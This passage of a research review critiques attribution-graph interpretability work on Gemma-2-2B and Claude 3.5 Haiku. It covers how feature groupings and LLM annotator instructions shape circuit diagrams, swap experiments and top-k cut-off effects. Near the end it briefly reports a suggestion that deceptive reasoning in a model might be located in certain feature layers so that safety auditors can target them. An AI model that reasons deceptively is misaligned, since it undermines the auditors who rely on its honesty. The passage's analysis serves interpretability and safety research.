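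A name can also make a feature look more specific than it is. The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 15 features that the pipeline labels "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. Birardi and Paulo count these as appropriate changes of role. But a feature's decoder directions are the same on every prompt, so its direct effect on the output can't favour Austin on one prompt and Sacramento on the other. These features more likely promote capitals or place names in general, and later layers or other features determine which one the model outputs.

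The name of a box changes the explanation of the circuit, even when the features and arrows stay the same. "Say (Austin)" suggests that the model has already found the answer by that point, while "say a capital" suggests that it still has to combine the idea of a capital with Texas.

### Late layers by definition

Birardi's first probe-prompting paper, from November 2025, finds that Say-X features sit late in the network, partly because its rules admit them only from layer 7 on. The paper proposes the question "Do all capital circuits concentrate Say-X features in layer 7+" for future studies, but under these rules the answer is yes for every circuit, whatever the model does.

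The reported mean layer of 16.4 leaves less room for a real effect than its distance from the cut-off suggests. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, and features spread evenly over the permitted ones would have a mean layer of

$$\frac{7 + 25}{2} = 16$$

The cut-off and an even spread would therefore be enough to produce roughly the reported number.

According to the paper's results table, 16.4 is the mean layer of the features that failed to transfer from the Dallas prompt to the Oakland prompt, so the number doesn't strictly describe Say-X features, either. Birardi compared the activation patterns of 39 features from the Dallas graph on the two prompts, and counted a feature as transferred if the cosine similarity of its patterns was above 0.80. Fourteen features failed, and the 25 that transferred had a mean layer of 6.3.

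This comparison doesn't use the Say-X rule, so the ten-layer gap is a real finding about these 39 features. The ones tied to a particular state or answer tend to come later. The finding rests on a single pair of prompts, which Birardi and Paulo later found to be unusually similar, at about the 93rd percentile for US states. Their 2026 version has broader evidence, which also doesn't use the roles. In all four subject areas, graphs for different entities shared more features in early layers than in late ones, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.0.

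The data don't establish that the late features are the ones that promote outputs. Most of the 14 features that failed to transfer were Say-X, but a layer-5 feature that promoted an answer could not have received that label because of the layer cut-off. A simple check is to count the features in layers 4 to 6 that meet every other condition for Say-X, which the 2026 rules often place in Review. If there are many, Say-X behaviour starts earlier than the cut-off implies. Measuring which tokens the features promote would be a better check.

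The same results contain a smaller case of circular reasoning. Birardi reports an average activation overlap of 1.000 for the transferred features and takes this as a sign that they do the same job on both prompts. But he had defined transfer by high overlap, so the average had to exceed 0.80.

### Instructions to a language-model annotator

Patel and colleagues publish the full instructions for their annotator, GPT-5 mini, so readers can see how much the instructions determine a diagram's shape. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt, the three most likely next tokens and a description of each feature. Its stated goal is a "cohesive attribution graph", in which a valid group should feel connected to at least one other. In a final pass, it drops groups that have no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning or the predicted output.

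A tidy path from question to answer is therefore weak evidence that the model's computation was tidy, because the annotator knew the answer and was told to remove anything that did not seem to lead to it. The instructions do provide some safeguards by requiring annotators to base group names on the feature descriptions, not the prompt, and to keep groups for competing answers.

The strictest rule forbids GPT-5 mini from merging "say X" features with "X" features, even if they play the same role in the circuit. So separate boxes for "capital" and "say a capital" in such a diagram do not show that the model separates them. One feature from the Dallas graph is active on the names of states and promotes "governor". GPT-5 mini described it as "say 'governor'". As a "say" feature, it can't join a group for states, and as a feature about governors, it has little to do with the answer, so it would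 probably end up ungrouped. Someone who judged it by its input could instead take it as evidence that the model is representing a state.

GPT-5 mini also may not create groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances" in the first phase, and in the final phase it must dissolve any that remain, such as "containment verb" and "[X] relation". On the Dallas prompt, the word "containing" links the city to its state, and Birardi's diagram data for the same prompt include groups named "containing" and "(containing) related". A reader of his results could conclude that Gemma-2-2B represents containment, but a reader of the other diagram would probably not come across the idea. The final phase makes an exception for words that have a clear meaning and are central to the reasoning, but an annotator has to decide when it applies.

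The rule is riskier for prompts where grammar determines the answer, as it does in three of the 15 prompts in the comparison with human annotators. One is "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The feature that matters there would be one for plural subjects. The general part of the instructions allows grammatical groups when the prompt is about grammar, which contradicts the ban in the first phase.

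Another rule requires GPT-5 mini to put features for unneeded senses of a word under a name like "capital (general)". One feature in the Dallas graph is mostly active on "capital" in texts about finance. The rule makes the diagram easier to read, but it hides the surprising fact that a finance feature contributed to an answer about geography.

Some of what these diagrams show does not depend on the instructions. On 100 two-step prompts about states and countries, the pipeline found a supernode for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97. The instruction to prefer specific names over general ones contributed to this result, because Patel and colleagues measured success by matching names. But they also found that suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activation made it more likely. These effects would have been the same if the supernodes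 had been given different names.

### Where the instructions miss known structure

Arithmetic is a useful test because researchers already have an account of how a model adds. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found one path that estimates the size of a sum and another that computes its last digit. Almost none of the names of the supernodes that Patel and colleagues obtained for addition problems described a step of this kind. 65 percent of the names referred to surface tokens, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29 percent referred to saying a number.

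The two published examples are 114 + 405 and 60 + 90. Gemma-2-2B produces numbers digit by digit, so these graphs explain only the first digit of each sum, the "5" of 519 and the "1" of 150. The first digit depends most on the rough size of the sum, so a good diagram would presumably have a group for size. The pipeline instead produced groups such as "year digits", "digits and currency" and "plus as 'at least'".

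These names probably went wrong because GPT-5 mini described each feature from five ordinary texts, where numbers are mostly years, prices and quantities. It had to use everyday vocabulary and names of at most five words. It was given neither a feature's layer nor its connections to other features, and a person would use those connections to recognise a step in a calculation. A feature that combines two digits can look like a feature for years if its example texts contain only years.

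The test can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of this limited evidence. Gemma-2-2B is also a much smaller model with a different kind of transcoder, and it may not add numbers the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Patel and colleagues expect that better descriptions and grouping steps could recover the structure. Until someone shows this, a mechanism's absence from one of their diagrams is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

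### Moving other states to Austin

Interventions can test whether a group's name correctly describes its effect. The Dallas graph is the only one in Birardi and Paulo's collection with a published human grouping, so they used it to compare that grouping with their own. For prompts about each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified features from the Dallas graph. They counted the swap as successful if the model then answered "Austin".

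Birardi and Paulo used the group names to choose which features to amplify. Each grouping had groups matching the city, the state and the capital, and they tried all seven combinations of these groups at several strengths. They counted a state as redirected if any attempt worked. As a control, they kept the human annotator's features but shuffled the names of the groups. They also amplified the most influential features in the graph without using any names.

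| Dallas features amplified | States redirected, of 49 | Success rate over all combinations | Average number amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups (458 features) | 40 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human groups (22 features) | 38 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 12.2% | 100 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 6.1% | 21 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 2.0% | 200 |
| Human groups, names shuffled | 0 | 0.0% | 3.4 |

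The shuffled names are the most informative control. The 22 features and the number of attempts stayed the same, but "Austin" now labeled the wrong features, and the answer didn't change for any state. The original names therefore carry information about what the features do to the output. The control is weakened because the shuffled groups happened to select less influential features, with under a third of the total influence. But influence alone doesn't explain the result, because the 100 most influential features had about ten times as much influence as the human groups and redirected only six states.

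The comparison with the most influential features favors the named groups, because seven combinations of named groups were tested but only one of unnamed features. If seven independent attempts each had a 12.2 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 60 percent of states. Comparing success rates over all combinations is fairer, and by that measure the named groups' rate is two to two and a half times as high.

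An earlier run suggests how large the combined effect of the names and the extra attempts can be. Birardi and Paulo had accidentally let the most influential features inherit names from their own pipeline, so the experiment could select among them by name. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then redirected 63, 69 and 82 percent of states, compared with 6, 12 and 2 percent without the names. They rightly discarded the earlier run as an unfair control, but it supports the view that selecting by name matters more than selecting by influence.

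The human and automatic groups succeeded about equally often, although the human groups amplified about 4 features and the automatic groups about 97. Only the human groups redirected Missouri and North Dakota, and only the automatic groups redirected Colorado. These results don't show which grouping is correct, because the test checks only whether amplifying the chosen features produces "Austin", and two quite different ways of dividing up the graph can both pass.

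The test is particularly insensitive to where one group ends and another begins. Suppose the combination that works for some state amplifies the "Texas" and "Austin" groups together. An annotator who had merged the two groups would have amplified the same features and got the same answer. But the merged diagram would have one step where the original has two, and the Dallas diagram is supposed to explain the number of steps.

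The study is also limited to one target graph, whose most influential features fit the named concepts unusually well. In every condition, the automatic pipeline supplied the features suppressed in each swap, an average of 1,253 per state. The study therefore never tested the human grouping on its own, and sharing this half of the procedure may have made the two groupings look more alike.

### Suppressing an answer and replacing it

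That shared half may matter less than its size suggests, because almost any large set of features can remove an answer. Birardi and Paulo also ran swaps between entities in four subject areas and compared their groups with random features from outside the groups, matched in number and layer. The table shows the results at the standard strength, with all three groups amplified.

| Subject | New answer appears: named groups | New answer appears: random | Old answer disappears: named groups | Old answer disappears: random |
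|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Books | 6.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Products | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

In three of the four subjects, random features removed the old answer more often than the named groups did. So if suppressing a supernode called "Texas" makes "Austin" disappear, that is only weak evidence that the name is right. The model's new answer is much more informative. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, the new answer fit the California label.

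Choosing the best combination of groups and the best strength for each swap raises the success rates considerably, to 72.8 percent for US states, 41.7 percent for products and 18.9 percent for paintings. In many swaps, amplifying only the features for the middle step or the answer worked better than amplifying all the features, including those for the words in the prompt. This gives some support for separating input features from the rest, since the separation predicts which features interfere with the swap.

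These tuned rates come from picking the best of many attempts, so they need an equally well-tuned control. Birardi and Paulo built one from the most influential features, matched to the named groups in total influence. It succeeded in 4.2 percent of swaps between states, compared with 72.8 percent for the named groups, and in 4.4 percent of swaps between books, compared with 77.8 percent. The control was tuned over strengths but not combinations, which again favors the named groups, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. For paintings, the comparison covered only 56 swaps, and the difference could be due to chance.

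The conference abstract of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* makes the stronger claim that the supernodes have the predicted steering behaviour in all four subjects. This overstates the result for paintings. The answers there are painters' first names, and names like "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations unrelated to art. The groups for the painter and the first name also overlap, since "Monet" already implies "Claude". When Birardi and Paulo amplified those two groups together, 89 of 90 swaps failed.

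A single failure can show that a group of features needs a different name. In one swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features in the "Kansas" supernode seem to stand for Kansas cities. The diagram would look the same with either name, but a reader could predict the mistake only if the supernode were named "Kansas cities".

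Some swaps work only with a whole group of features, so they can't confirm that each feature belongs in it. To make the model name Mark Zuckerberg in place of the founder of Alibaba, Birardi and Paulo had to amplify all 67 features they had grouped for Facebook. Amplifying only the one, three, five or ten most influential features never worked at any strength.

### Features just below the cut-off

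The dictionary determines which features are active before anyone sorts them. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied a type of sparse autoencoder that gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. An attribution graph contains only the selected features and is built on the assumption that an intervention does not change which features are selected.

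For example, suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9, so the third is inactive. An intervention in an earlier layer lowers the second score slightly, to 2.8. The attribution graph predicts activations of 5.0, 2.8 and 0. But the third feature now has the second-highest score, so it replaces the second as an active feature, and the true activations are 5.0, 0 and 2.9.

Li found that this happens most of the time. In five public pairs of autoencoders for small models, setting one feature to zero changed the selection in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top $k$ again. If $p$ is the list of scores, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted change, $z$ the original activations and $P$ a filter that keeps only the originally selected features, the two predictions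 are

$$\hat{z}_{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

On one pair for Pythia-70M, selecting again reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change would score 1.

The margin graph predicted features better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li put each graph's predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one, while predicting no change would have given 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's description of the model changes more than the model does. A change in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would cancel much of this difference, but the experiment held that part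 fixed.

The margin paper is about a numerical cut-off, not human categories, but it shows a limit on what any sorting of a graph can cover. If someone suppresses the "Texas" supernode, features that no annotator has seen may become active in the next layer, and these are missing from the diagram. The verb experiment suggests that leaving them out may do little harm to predictions about the answer. The omission matters more for claims about which features carry out a step.

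It is uncertain how far this applies to the Dallas graphs. With an autoencoder that keeps every positive score, features that crossed the boundary made up only about 5 percent of the change, because their activations start from zero and grow gradually. The transcoder that Birardi and Paulo use has a separate threshold for each feature, so its activations can jump too, but Li did not measure that kind of model.

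The cut-off can also make two groups' graphs look more different than they are. Li translated graphs between autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. The translation recovered 85 percent of a graph using all the other autoencoder's features, but 47 percent using only the selected ones. Adding back the 10 percent of unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered about three-quarters of the loss. Two teams that compared only their selected features might blame their categories for a difference that the cut-off introduced before they sorted any features.

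### Hypotheses and explanations

Researchers who make these diagrams answer most of this criticism by saying that a diagram is only a starting point. Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs "provide hypotheses", and they call their simplified diagrams "subjectively determined". Patel and colleagues likewise treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. On this view, a grouping only needs to be useful enough to suggest an experiment, and a bad grouping will fail when somebody runs that experiment.

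The same papers also offer diagrams as explanations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku performs "genuine two-step reasoning" on the Dallas prompt and also uses a shortcut. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the announcement of the public software, says attribution graphs partially reveal the steps a model took. Arora and colleagues say circuit tracing aims to explain the computations behind a behaviour. Birardi goes furthest, suggesting that deceptive reasoning might occur in Relationship features in early and middle layers and that safety auditors could use this to choose which layers to examine. This suggestion depends heavily on the Relationship category, which may not contain relations because its rule measures only how evenly a feature's activity is spread.

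The reply works for the basic two-step claim, because the swap from Texas to California supports it however an annotator groups the Texas features. It works less well for details that a reader takes from the diagram alone, because an experiment on whole supernodes doesn't test them. These details include the number of steps, whether any step represents a relation, and which layers a category lies in.

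Some of the checks also can't fail. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. For this reason, they regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

A diagram's categories affect which hypotheses researchers think of testing, even when the diagram itself is treated as a hypothesis. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, mainly from the names of its supernodes. They reviewed only 10 graphs by hand and found two of them interesting. They would have been unlikely to review a graph whose most unusual feature had been left ungrouped.

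One of the two graphs the researchers picked is for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Several supernodes concern rivers, although the text never mentions water, and the model later writes "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the river features reflect planning. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features could also be active because the next word is likely to be part of a river's name. If suppressing them made "Fork" less likely, that would be consistent with both explanations. A more telling experiment would suppress them only at the word "North", keep "Fork" in the text, and check whether the model still names a river.
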